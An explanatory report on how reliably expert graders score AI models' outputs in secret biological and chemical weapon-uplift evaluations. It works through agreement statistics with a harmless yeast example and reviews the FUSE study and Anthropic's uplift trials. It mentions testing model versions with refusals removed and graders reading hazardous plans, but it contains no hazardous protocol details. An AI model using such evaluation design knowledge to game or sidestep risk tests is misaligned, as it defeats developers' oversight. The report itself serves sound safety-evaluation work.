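# Grader reliability when hazardous evaluation rubrics cannot be published

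## What do the experts grade, and why is the rubric secret?

Companies that develop large AI models test whether the models could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. They summarise the results in a model report (also called a system card or model card) published with the model. The results influence how strong the safeguards are and whether the company releases the model. Software marks some of these tests. For others, a few specialists read what the model wrote, or what people wrote with its help, and score it with a rubric, a written guide to which features of a response earn or lose points. Developers publish the scores but hardly ever the rubric.

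### Where software can mark and where it cannot

Marking a multiple-choice test takes no judgement. In its model report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) describes 322 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question sets out a laboratory problem and four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one, which a short script can check with the same result every time. Astra scored 55.78%, compared with an average of 22.1% for the 36 virologists SecureBio recruited.

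It is hard to say what such a score means for real risk. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the tests of eight developers and concluded that a poor result is reassuring while a good one is ambiguous, since question sets leave out most of what makes laboratory work difficult. The format has quirks of its own, too. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, note that answer options can contain accidental cues, and that multiple-choice scores may correlate poorly with scores on open questions. (They also mention a point on the other side: questions with several correct options are sometimes harder than open ones, where a model can cover thin knowledge with fluent writing.)

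Developers worry about a model that could take someone through a long chain of practical work. Testing for this means judging a plan or a protocol, and there are many ways to write a good one. Automatic marking can err in both directions. In its September 2026 model report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the scoring for one automated biology design task may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not function. An expert therefore has to read the answer, or at least write the rubric and check the marking.

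### Three formats that rely on experts

The format closest to the multiple-choice test is the long written answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes long-form questions with detailed rubrics that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. An autograder, a model that scores responses with a rubric, marked the answers. OpenAI checked its agreement with one "trusted biosecurity expert" and adjusted the rubric after that expert's feedback, so the scores reflect some human judgement even though the autograder assigned them. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports a human expert baseline of roughly 20% on the Gryphon questions and scores near 0% for the released models, because those models always refuse. Testers therefore often measure what a model knows by using a version that does not refuse, and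 graders read material that no ordinary user should get.

An uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. The score describes a person and a model together, and the result is the difference between the groups. OpenAI ran an early trial with biology experts and students, and reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement in accuracy. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials in biology and other fields. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials, with a median of 110 participants.

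Some uplift trials don't need expert graders. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience carried out a routine procedure with bacteria. The researchers recorded which segments each participant completed, and mass spectrometry confirmed the end product. They could test performance directly because the task was harmless. Participants can't be allowed to carry out a weapons procedure, so in trials of more dangerous tasks they write plans, and experts judge whether the plans would work.

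In expert red teaming, a specialist works with the model directly, pushes it towards a harmful goal and rates how much it helped. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks by this interaction. In the April 2026 model report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had its experts rate uplift from 0 to 4 and feasibility from 0 to 3. On the uplift scale, 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 means rare insight on the level of a world-leading expert. Anthropic treats a median of 2 or more as a meaningful signal. Experts normally rate their own sessions, so two experts' ratings usually refer to different conversations.

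### What a rubric contains

A harmless example can stand in for the real thing. Suppose a pupil, or an AI model, has to write instructions for a school experiment on whether sugar makes yeast produce more gas. Yeast, warm water and sugar go into a bottle, a balloon goes over the neck, and the size of the balloon shows how much gas has formed. The rubric divides the experiment into 20 steps worth one point each, so the top score is 20. Three of the steps also carry a flag for a critical failure, an error that ruins the experiment however good the rest is. Five of the 20 lines might look like this:

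| Step | What earns the point | Critical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Water at 35 to 40 °C | Water hot enough to kill the yeast |
| 6 | The same weighed amount of dried yeast in each bottle | No live yeast |
| 9 | One bottle without sugar, for comparison | None |
| 12 | Balloon sealed tightly over the neck | Gas can escape |
| 17 | Balloon measured every ten minutes | None |

Points and flags can rank responses differently. A response that calls for boiling water but gets everything else right earns 19 points, but the balloon would not inflate. Another response with sloppy measuring and no labels might earn 14 and still show the effect.

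Rubrics for hazardous tasks seem to have the same two layers. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample grading instructions, a correctly described step earns one point, and a step with a critical error or too little detail to carry out earns nothing. Anthropic used a 96-point rubric in one of its uplift trials, with 18 "critical-failure gates", any one of which would fail the whole procedure. A red-team scale describes each level in a sentence or so and leaves far more to the expert's judgment.

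Even the yeast rubric requires some judgment from the grader. A response that says "use warm water" without giving a temperature may or may not deserve the point for step 3.

### Why the rubric stays secret

Some of the tests developers use are public. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use skills (useful for both ordinary science and misuse), and private tests of high-risk capabilities. Some reasons for keeping a rubric private apply to more of the rubric than others do.

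The most obvious reason for keeping the rubric secret is that it is in effect an answer key. A question about a dangerous procedure may reveal little, but the rubric lists the steps, the standard each must meet and the mistakes that would ruin the result. Someone with a poor plan could use it to find the plan's faults. That makes the rubric an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting sorts the parts of a test into three tiers. Harmless example tasks belong in the public tier. Detailed methods generally belong in the tier shared within trusted networks, and private datasets in the private tier, open only to developers, evaluators and government bodies that need them for a decision.

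This reason covers the technical content of the steps, especially the critical failures, but not the number of points, the range of possible scores or the rule for settling disputes between graders. Disclosing that the yeast rubric has 20 steps and three flags reveals nothing about yeast. Anthropic prints its red-team scales in full, which suggests that a general scale is safe to publish. Ho and Berg doubted in 2025 that information hazards could fully explain what developers withhold, because model reports also left out harmless facts such as the range of possible scores, and they seem clearly right on that point.

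Another concern is contamination. Models learn from a lot of web text, so a published rubric could end up in the training data, and a later model might then score well by recalling the answers. OpenAI describes one of its question sets as uncontaminated because nobody has published it, and Anthropic gives the same reason for its confidence in two tests built on unpublished biological sequences. This concern applies to every line of a rubric, including the harmless ones, and would apply equally to a test about a harmless organism such as yeast. Contamination stops mattering once a developer retires the test, but a dangerous answer key is still dangerous after that.

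The law may also forbid release. US classification rules cover information that the government owns, controls or commissions, so they normally don't apply to a rubric that private experts write for a private company. They can apply if the experts draw on classified work or if a government agency supplies the test. Officials may then classify the whole document, even if each item in it is unclassified. Export controls are narrower. They restrict transfers of technical know-how about listed agents and equipment, so they affect only the technical lines of a rubric. Under US law, showing such know-how to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the country, so the controls may limit who can grade as much as what can be published. It is hard for outsiders to tell how often the law is the actual reason a rubric is withheld; the Frontier Model Forum bases its tiers on hazards and proprietary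 concerns.

The remaining reason for keeping rubrics secret is proprietary. A good rubric takes many hours of scarce expert time, the contractor who wrote it may want to sell it again, and competitors could learn from it how a company tests. Paskov and colleagues found that the researchers did not expect to publish 3 of the 16 studies, for proprietary or security reasons. An owner can cite commercial interest to withhold an entire rubric, including its harmless lines. When the request comes from an independent reviewer rather than the public, this is the weakest of the reasons for secrecy, because a confidentiality agreement addresses most of the concern. It also deserves some suspicion. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find, since an alarming result brings extra safety work.

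### Who the graders are

Graders of hazardous material must be experts whom a company, a contractor or a government has cleared to see it. Many come from virology, biodefence and consultancies that work for governments. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI chose Gryphon for its experience with dangerous agents in a national security setting. Biodefence experts graded the plans in the 2025 trials that Anthropic describes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Deloitte as the grader, and SepalAI and Mercor, which supply contract specialists to AI companies, as the source of the participants. Deloitte acquired Gryphon's business in 2024, so some of the same people may well have worked on one leading developer's rubrics and another's grades. Outside evaluators also use their own staff, as in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release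 Testing Report*, which includes a manual assessment by its scientists.

Recruitment appears to run mostly through such contractors and professional networks. Developers publish little about how they vet experts. Vetting usually involves a confidentiality agreement and a check of identity, credentials and employment history, and anyone who works with classified material also needs a government clearance. Published descriptions tend to cover the experts' competence, not how developers decide whom to trust with hazardous answers. For example, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the experts behind OpenAI's biology tests hold a doctorate in a relevant field and have at least a year of laboratory experience.

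The pool of graders is small because few people meet every requirement. One of OpenAI's rubric-graded sets covers expertise that only a few biologists in the world have. A grader with the right knowledge also needs clearance and time to read long technical documents, and ideally did not write the rubric, take part in the red teaming or work for the developer. Anthropic's April 2026 exercise drew on more than a dozen experts in biology and only two in chemistry. Cleared graders are presumably even scarcer than researchers who run uplift trials, who are also few. When Paskov and colleagues asked interviewees to suggest more of these researchers, they often heard names already on their list.

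### Validity, reliability and severity

Validity is how well a score measures what it should. Step 9 of the yeast rubric, the bottle without sugar, is not flagged. That is correct if the aim is to inflate a balloon, but if the aim is to find out what sugar does, leaving out this comparison ruins the experiment, and the rubric is wrong however carefully people apply it. For hazardous tasks, the largest gap is between writing a protocol and carrying it out in the lab. Anthropic warns that even a protocol with a perfect score would be difficult to carry out. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that a trial studies one route to a harmful outcome, so finding no uplift there does not rule out uplift through other routes.

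Reliability is how consistent a response's score would be across different graders, or from the same grader on different days. The vague "warm water" answer lowers reliability if one grader accepts it and another wants a number. High reliability does not guarantee validity, since five graders can agree perfectly while applying the same mistaken rubric. But unreliable scores are also less valid, because a score that depends heavily on who gave it is a poor measure of the response.

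Some disagreement is chance, and some of it is a steady habit. Severity is a grader's steady tendency to score lower than other graders do. A simple way to write this down is

score = quality − severity + chance error,

where quality is the average mark that a large number of competent graders would give. Over a hundred responses the chance errors largely cancel. The severity doesn't, because it enters every score with the same sign.

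How much that matters depends on how the score is used. Suppose pupils average 15 points on the yeast task with an AI model's help and 11 without it. A grader who is two points more severe would report 13 and 9. The difference is still 4, so a comparison between the groups is still valid, provided the same grader marks both and is equally strict with each. But if the school has decided that an average of 14 counts as a worrying level of skill, the pupils with AI help would reach it under the more lenient grader and miss it under the stricter one, with the same answers.

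The ratings from a real panel may not show which kind of disagreement has occurred. Anthropic reports that in the red teaming of Claude Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. Each expert rated a separate conversation, so the three ratings cannot show whether the third expert was severe, had a bad session, or noticed errors that the other two missed.

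## How is agreement between graders measured?

To measure agreement, at least two graders have to score the same responses independently. Graders who discuss a response before scoring it will agree more closely, but ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark point out in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that figures based on such scores no longer measure reliability. According to ten Hove and colleagues, the same ratings can also be labelled "poor" under one statistic and "almost perfect" under another, so a researcher defending a rubric could choose the statistic that makes it look most reliable.

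### Yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose two graders read 100 yeast protocols and judge each one workable or not.

| | B: workable | B: not workable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: workable | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A: not workable | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of responses on which the verdicts match, here (90 + 2) / 100 = 92%. It is easy to understand, but some of the agreement may be due to chance. Two people who each accepted six protocols at random and rejected the rest would also agree on most protocols, because they would both reject most of them.

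Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, proposed kappa in 1960 to take luck out of the figure:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Chance agreement depends on how often each grader uses each verdict. Both graders here say yes 6% of the time, so by chance they would both say yes in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of cases and both say no in 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, for a total of 0.8872. They actually agreed in 0.92 of cases, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. This means the graders achieved about 3 of the roughly 11 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance.

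*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) keeps this formula but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that graders agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and that they guess on only some responses. A guess between two verdicts matches the other grader's verdict half the time. Nobody can observe how often graders guess, so Gwet approximates it as 4 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yes verdicts. This is 1 when half the verdicts are yes, and close to 0 when nearly all the verdicts are the same. For the yeast protocols it is 4 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.2256, and half of that, 0.1128, is the chance agreement. The resulting statistic, AC1, is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or about 0.91.

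### Why the figures diverge when successes are rare

The same 100 pairs of verdicts give a kappa of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.91. If the graders had made the same eight disagreements but agreed on 46 workable and 46 unworkable protocols, both figures would be 0.84. The gap comes entirely from how the two measures estimate chance agreement. When both graders say yes equally often, the two estimates add up to 1 (here 0.8872 for kappa and 0.1128 for AC1), so as successes become rarer, one rises exactly as much as the other falls. Kappa's estimate is high here because two graders who usually say no would often agree by luck, while AC1's is low because Gwet takes that shared habit as a sign that the graders seldom guessed.

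Statisticians call kappa's low values in such cases the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases. Hazard tests can easily be well past that point, since most attempts at a difficult protocol may fail. It is common in other evaluations of AI, too. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, with a reported kappa of 0.00 both times. (With perfect agreement, kappa can only miss 1 if every score is identical. The formula then divides zero by zero, so the second 0.00 is a convention, not a result.)

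Gwet considers kappa's behaviour a defect, and there is a good argument for this view. Suppose two graders are each right 95% of the time, on workable and unworkable protocols alike, and make their errors independently. They agree on 90.5% of protocols, whatever share of them is workable. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 if half the protocols are workable, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are, even though the graders are equally accurate in all three cases.

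But the low kappa does reflect a real problem. When only 1% of protocols are workable, each of these graders raises about five false alarms for every workable protocol it finds. Most of their "workable" verdicts are therefore wrong, and those are the verdicts people care about most in a hazard test.

AC1 has the opposite weakness. Suppose grader B stops reading and says no to all 100 protocols, while grader A still says yes to six. Agreement rises to 94% and AC1 to 0.94, while kappa drops to 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports kappas of 0.000 for sets where one annotator chose the more common answer every time, and treats the high AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. That may well be right, but an annotator who had stopped paying attention would have produced the same pattern.

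*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, notes that recent studies with very uneven categories report AC1 alongside kappa. Reporting both is better than reporting either alone, but publishing the table of four counts is better still, because readers can calculate both figures from it and see how well the graders agree on the rare verdict. In the example, each grader called six protocols workable, and only four of those 12 verdicts matched the other grader's. Agreement on "workable" is therefore one third, against 96% for "not workable". That one third is probably the most useful number in the example for a test meant to detect a few dangerous successes, and publishing the counts reveals nothing about what the rubric contains.

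### Ratings on a scale

On a scale from 0 to 4, like the one Anthropic's red-team experts used for uplift, a 2 against a 3 is a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 4. Ordinary kappa treats them alike. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and otherwise keeps the same formula, with the credit counted in both observed and chance agreement. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, sets out the two usual schemes:

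linear credit = 1 − gap / longest possible gap

quadratic credit = 1 − (gap / longest possible gap)²

On the 0-to-4 scale, scores one level apart get 0.75 credit with linear weights and about 0.94 with quadratic ones. Scores two levels apart get 0.5 and 0.75, and a 0 paired with a 4 gets no credit under either. Quadratic weights therefore penalize small gaps only lightly, which is a problem if the scale has a threshold. A split between 1 and 2 gets the same credit as a split between 3 and 4, but only the first could change the conclusion, because Anthropic's threshold is a median of 2. Readers therefore also need to know how often the graders' scores fell on the same side of the threshold.

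Weighted kappa can also be low despite high agreement when scores are lopsided. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated the form of legal summaries. They gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the scores fell in one category. For such data, researchers often report Gwet's AC2, a weighted version of AC1, alongside weighted kappa.

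Kappa in its basic form also needs two graders who have both scored everything. Panels of vetted experts rarely work like that, since each expert may have time for only some of the responses. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, handles any number of graders and any pattern of missing scores, as long as at least some responses have two:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

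Observed disagreement is the average squared distance between two graders' scores for the same response. Expected disagreement is the average squared distance between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. For a yes-or-no verdict, the distance is 0 or 1. For other scores, the analyst has to choose how to measure distance, and the choice affects the result. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers, 12 items and seven missing ratings. Alpha is 0.74 if the scores are treated as unordered categories, about 0.82 if treated as ranks, and 0.85 if treated as numbers with equal steps.

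For the yeast protocols, the pool holds 200 verdicts: 188 noes and 12 yeses. With eight disagreements, alpha is 1 − (199 × 8) / (188 × 12), or 0.29, almost the same as kappa. Alpha therefore solves the problem of missing scores but not that of rare successes. Fleiss's kappa, the usual version of kappa for three or more graders, does not solve the problem of rare successes either. Klein shows that it is nearly the same calculation as alpha.

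### Point totals and the intraclass correlation

When graders add up points, as on the 20-point yeast rubric, exact matches are rare and not very important. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. Write Q for the variance of quality across responses, S for the variance of severity across graders, and E for the variance of everything left over. (E includes any grader's peculiar reaction to a particular response.) Two versions of the ICC for a single grader are then:

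consistency ICC = Q / (Q + E)

absolute-agreement ICC = Q / (Q + S + E)

The consistency version ignores severity. Koo and Li (2016) explain in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* that it reflects how closely one grader's scores match another's plus a constant, whereas absolute agreement requires the scores themselves to match. Ten Hove and colleagues recommend absolute agreement for comparing scores with a fixed criterion, such as a pass mark. Consistency is enough for ranking responses or comparing groups, as in an uplift trial, provided the same graders score everything. If different graders score different responses, severity no longer cancels out, and part of S has to go back into the formula. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) suggest in *Intraclass correlation* calculating both, because a consistency ICC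 clearly above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of systematic differences between graders.

If the final score is the average of a panel of k graders, much of their error cancels, and the ICC is higher:

panel ICC for absolute agreement = Q / (Q + (S + E) / k)

For consistency, S drops out here as well. A single-grader ICC of 0.60 becomes 0.82 for the average of three graders. Either figure can be correct. If three experts try out a rubric together but only one of them marks each response in the real test, the relevant figure is 0.60. (These formulas come from generalizability theory, a method for splitting score variation by source that can also handle sources other than graders.)

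Like the other statistics, the ICC depends on which responses the graders scored. In both sets below, grader B scores every response exactly three points lower than grader A does.

| Set | Grader A | Grader B | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied responses | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Similar responses | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

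The severity gap is three points in both sets, and S is 4.5 in both, but Q is 40 in the varied set and only 2.5 in the similar one. A three-point gap is small compared with the differences of up to 16 points between the varied responses, but large compared with the differences of up to four points between the similar ones. Both consistency figures are perfect because their formulas do not include S. If a response counted as worrying at 14 points or more, grader A would flag three of the similar responses and grader B would flag none. Even in the varied set, where the ICC is 0.90, the graders would disagree about one response in five.

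A developer of a hazard test might check its graders on a deliberately mixed set of answers, from hopeless to expert, and report an excellent ICC. But one strong model's answers to a single task could all fall within a few points of each other, and the ICC would be weak evidence that graders can reliably tell those answers apart. Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied samples and at least three graders for a reliability study. This is sensible, but the samples should vary about as much as the responses in the actual test.

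Ten Hove and colleagues suggest that when the score itself matters and not just the ranking, the standard error of measurement may be more informative than a measure of how reliably graders rank the responses. For a single grader, this error is the square root of S + E, roughly the distance in points between one grader's score and the average that many graders would give. It is about 2.1 points in both sets above. When a specific threshold decides the outcome, an ICC calculated for that threshold may be more useful than a general one, according to the same paper. It also asks researchers to publish all the variance components so that readers can calculate the ICC that suits their purpose.

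The type of score and its intended use settle most of the choice between measures:

| Score | Suitable measure | What to ask for with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workable or not; critical failure or not | Kappa and AC1 | The counts for each pair of verdicts |
| Level on a short scale | Weighted kappa | The weights; agreement about the threshold |
| Either of these, with some scores missing | Krippendorff's alpha | The definition of distance |
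| Points, compared with a fixed mark | Absolute-agreement ICC | Each grader's average; the standard error |
| Points, compared between groups | Consistency ICC | Whether the same graders scored both groups |

### How high is high enough?

Reports often describe an agreement score with a word. The most popular labels for kappa come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. For the ICC, Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. A value of 0.45 is therefore moderate as a kappa but poor as an ICC.

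Neither scale is based on evidence about how much agreement a decision needs. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified the same patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. For the 149 patients from Winnipeg, the neurologists chose the same category 64 times. One put 84 patients in the "certain" category and the other put 44. Kappa is about 0.21, which is "fair" on their scale. Koo and Li also say that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, says that good agreement depends on what the assessment is for, which seems right. Agreement that is adequate for ranking two models may be much too low for deciding whether to release one.

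The same ratings can also get different Landis and Koch labels depending on the statistic. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applied both statistics to clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. For one disorder, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which are labeled "moderate" and "substantial". The yeast graders would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the labels for AC1 because its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

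Labels also hide uncertainty. If one of the eight split verdicts had been a joint yes, the yeast graders' kappa would have been 0.42 ("moderate") instead of 0.29 ("fair"). A standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.65, which runs from "poor" to "substantial". The interval is wide because only ten of the hundred protocols got a yes from either grader. Because of this uncertainty, Koo and Li apply their labels to the whole confidence interval. An ICC of 0.932 with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965 counts as "good to excellent" rather than "excellent". Klein describes Gwet's remedy, which is to use the highest label that the true value reaches with a probability of at least 95%.

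### Agreement and correctness

All of these statistics are calculated only from the graders' scores, so they don't measure whether a protocol would work. If both yeast graders believe that hotter water always makes yeast more active, they will both pass a protocol that kills it, and the calculation will count this as agreement. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models acting as judges can agree with one another without agreeing with any independent ground truth.

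Gwet's derivation of AC1 treats every verdict as either a random guess or a correct classification, so it doesn't account for graders who are confident and wrong. Graders of hazardous material may be especially prone to sharing such errors, because they come from a small pool and may have had similar training or worked for the same contractor.

High agreement still matters because reliability limits how valid a score can be. In the standard theory, if a single grader's consistency ICC is 0.49, the correlation between that grader's scores and any outside measure of success cannot exceed 0.7, the square root of 0.49. But a high ICC does not guarantee any minimum correlation, since graders with an ICC of 0.95 could be measuring fluent prose or length. A teacher grading yeast protocols can check the scores by following some of the protocols and watching the balloons. Testers cannot do that with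 a weapons protocol, so they need other evidence of correctness. For instance, they can plant known errors in responses and count how many the graders catch.

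## How well have graders of hazardous outputs agreed?

Published figures on agreement between experts who score hazardous answers are rare. The fullest set comes from FUSE, a framework Jin and colleagues used to test twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology. Three experts agreed closely on which answers were better, but one graded much more strictly than the other two. Anthropic describes its expert-graded trials in some detail but gives no agreement figure for those in its reports on Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

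### Three experts and a hundred responses

GPT-4o-mini did most of the grading in FUSE. To check its scores, Jin and colleagues had three experts in chemical and biological safety score 50 conversations for defence (how well a model held to its refusals) and 50 answers for harm (how usable the dangerous content was). Each score is the sum of four components worth up to 25 points each. The experts worked independently, from sheets that showed neither the name of the model being tested nor GPT-4o-mini's score.

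| | Defence | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-expert ICC, absolute agreement (95% interval) | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.95) | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.90) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Kappa for a verdict of safe, borderline or unsafe | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Each expert's average score | 62.9, 62.1, 51.2 | 46.1, 43.7, 36.3 |
| Autograder's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |

The experts' averages suggest weaker agreement than the ICCs do. With a pass mark of 60 for defence, the average conversation would pass with two of the experts and fail with the third. The ICC is still high because the conversations differed so much in quality that a gap of 11 or 12 points between experts has little effect on it. The three averages have a variance of about 43, so severity and error together (S + E in the ICC formula) must be at least that large. For the ICC to reach 0.91, the variance in quality must then be at least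 440, a standard deviation of 21 points. The standard error of measurement for one expert is at least 6.5 points on defence and 5 on harm.

The strict expert scored in steps of five and never used the top of the scale on the harm items. When Jin and colleagues stretched this expert's harm scores to the full range, the ICC rose from 0.85 to 0.91. More than a third of the disagreement on harm therefore came from how one person used the scale, which a short training session could probably have fixed. The strict expert may also have been right and the other two too generous.

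Agreement was weakest on innovation, the component of the harm score that concerns whether an answer goes beyond what is publicly documented. The experts' averages were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25, and alpha was 0.54. The ICC was 0.71 for the average of three experts, which corresponds to about 0.45 for a single expert, a value that Koo and Li label poor. If Jin and colleagues list the experts in the same order throughout, the expert who was strictest overall gave the highest marks for innovation, so an expert's strictness can vary across the parts of a rubric.

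This weakness in grading innovation matters for other tests, because innovation is close to what people mean by uplift. Experts using Anthropic's red-team scale also have to judge how much a model adds to what textbooks and a web search provide.

The FUSE figures may not carry over to long weapons plans. Of the 200 questions that produced the harm answers, 84 came from a public benchmark on laboratory safety and 66 from one on laboratory protocols, so some of what the experts graded was probably fairly mild. A plan that someone spent two days writing gives graders far more to disagree about, although a detailed rubric may partly offset this.

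### The autograder's offset

The autograder scored 23.8 points above the experts' average on defence and 18.4 points above it on harm. Because the two scales run in opposite directions, its marks made the models look safer on defence and more dangerous on harm. The size of the offset also depended on the response. Jin and colleagues sorted the items by the verdict of most of the experts and found these median offsets:

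| Experts' verdict | Defence | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The autograder's defence scores were close to the experts' when a model had behaved safely and 46 points too high when it had not. This is about the worst pattern for a safety test, because the errors are largest in the cases the test is meant to find. The autograder's harm scores were close to the experts' for answers the experts considered unsafe and far too high for safe ones. Subtracting a constant does not help much. Taking 23.8 points off every defence score would leave the typical unsafe conversation 22 points too high and put the typical safe one 20 points too low.

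Jin and colleagues conclude that the autograder can rank models but cannot measure absolute risk. Its rank correlation with the experts' average score was 0.78 on defence and 0.63 on harm. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.63 means that the autograder and the experts would agree on which of two answers is more harmful about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings of models should be steadier, since each model's harm score averages at least 154 answers.

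But the twelve models' average harm scores were also close, all within 8.6 points of each other, or within 4.6 points after Jin and colleagues converted them to the experts' scale. The strictest and most lenient experts were 9.8 points apart. If different experts had marked different models, the choice of expert could have decided most of the ranking.

### Anthropic's uplift trials

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven leading developers and listed a single human uplift trial, Anthropic's. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

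Anthropic's model report on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) gives average scores of 25% for the internet group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, and expresses the result as a ratio of about 2.5. A grader who is equally harsh on every plan changes this ratio but not the difference between the groups. If a grader took ten points off every plan, which is less than the largest gap between experts on defence in FUSE, the averages would be 15% and 53% and the ratio would be 3.5. If a grader added ten points to every plan, the ratio would be 2.1. This matters because the trial was part of the evidence that led Anthropic to release the model with stricter safeguards.

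The rubric with 96 points and 18 critical-failure gates comes from a virology protocol trial in the April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists without a weapons background 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. The 12 participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Six others had only the internet, and the model also wrote five protocols on its own. Anthropic does not say how many people graded the protocols, whether they knew which group a protocol came from, or how often they agreed.

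Even so, grader error probably did not hide a notable result. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the participants with Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. To hide such a result, the graders would have had to wrongly fail the average protocol at two or three gates. That is possible, since the largest gap between the FUSE experts on defence, as a share of the scale, would be about two gates out of 18. But graders probably differ less on gates, because a gate requires a narrower judgement than a score out of 25.

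Comparisons between models are less reliable. Participants averaged 5.6 critical failures in an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 in a later trial with its successor. Anthropic points out that the earlier participants had four days for the task instead of three. Stricter graders in the later trial could also explain the difference, and Anthropic does not say whether the same people graded both trials.

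A second grader would have helped a lot here. Twelve protocols with 18 gates each give 216 verdicts, about 52 of them failures at the reported average. That is enough for an informative table of counts, at the price of having one more expert read 12 documents. (The verdicts on a single protocol are not independent, so the table would be less precise than 216 separate cases would make it.)

For a catastrophic scenario trial in the same report, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to produce a detailed plan. Anthropic says that "multiple external expert graders" assessed the plans independently, but not how many graders there were or how it combined their verdicts. The combination rule matters because Anthropic was looking for even one plan that graders judged both substantially uplifted and credibly executable. If each grader wrongly passes 5% of bad plans, a lone grader has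 a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten bad plans. If three graders make their errors independently and all have to pass the same plan, the chance is about 1 in 800. No plan met the standard, which is strong evidence if one grader's approval was enough, but much weaker evidence if approval had to be unanimous.

Anthropic contrasts the participants' plans with those of its expert red-teamers, who consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios. But the red-teamers judged their own plans, while outside experts judged the participants' plans. People may grade their own work more generously, which could explain part of the difference.

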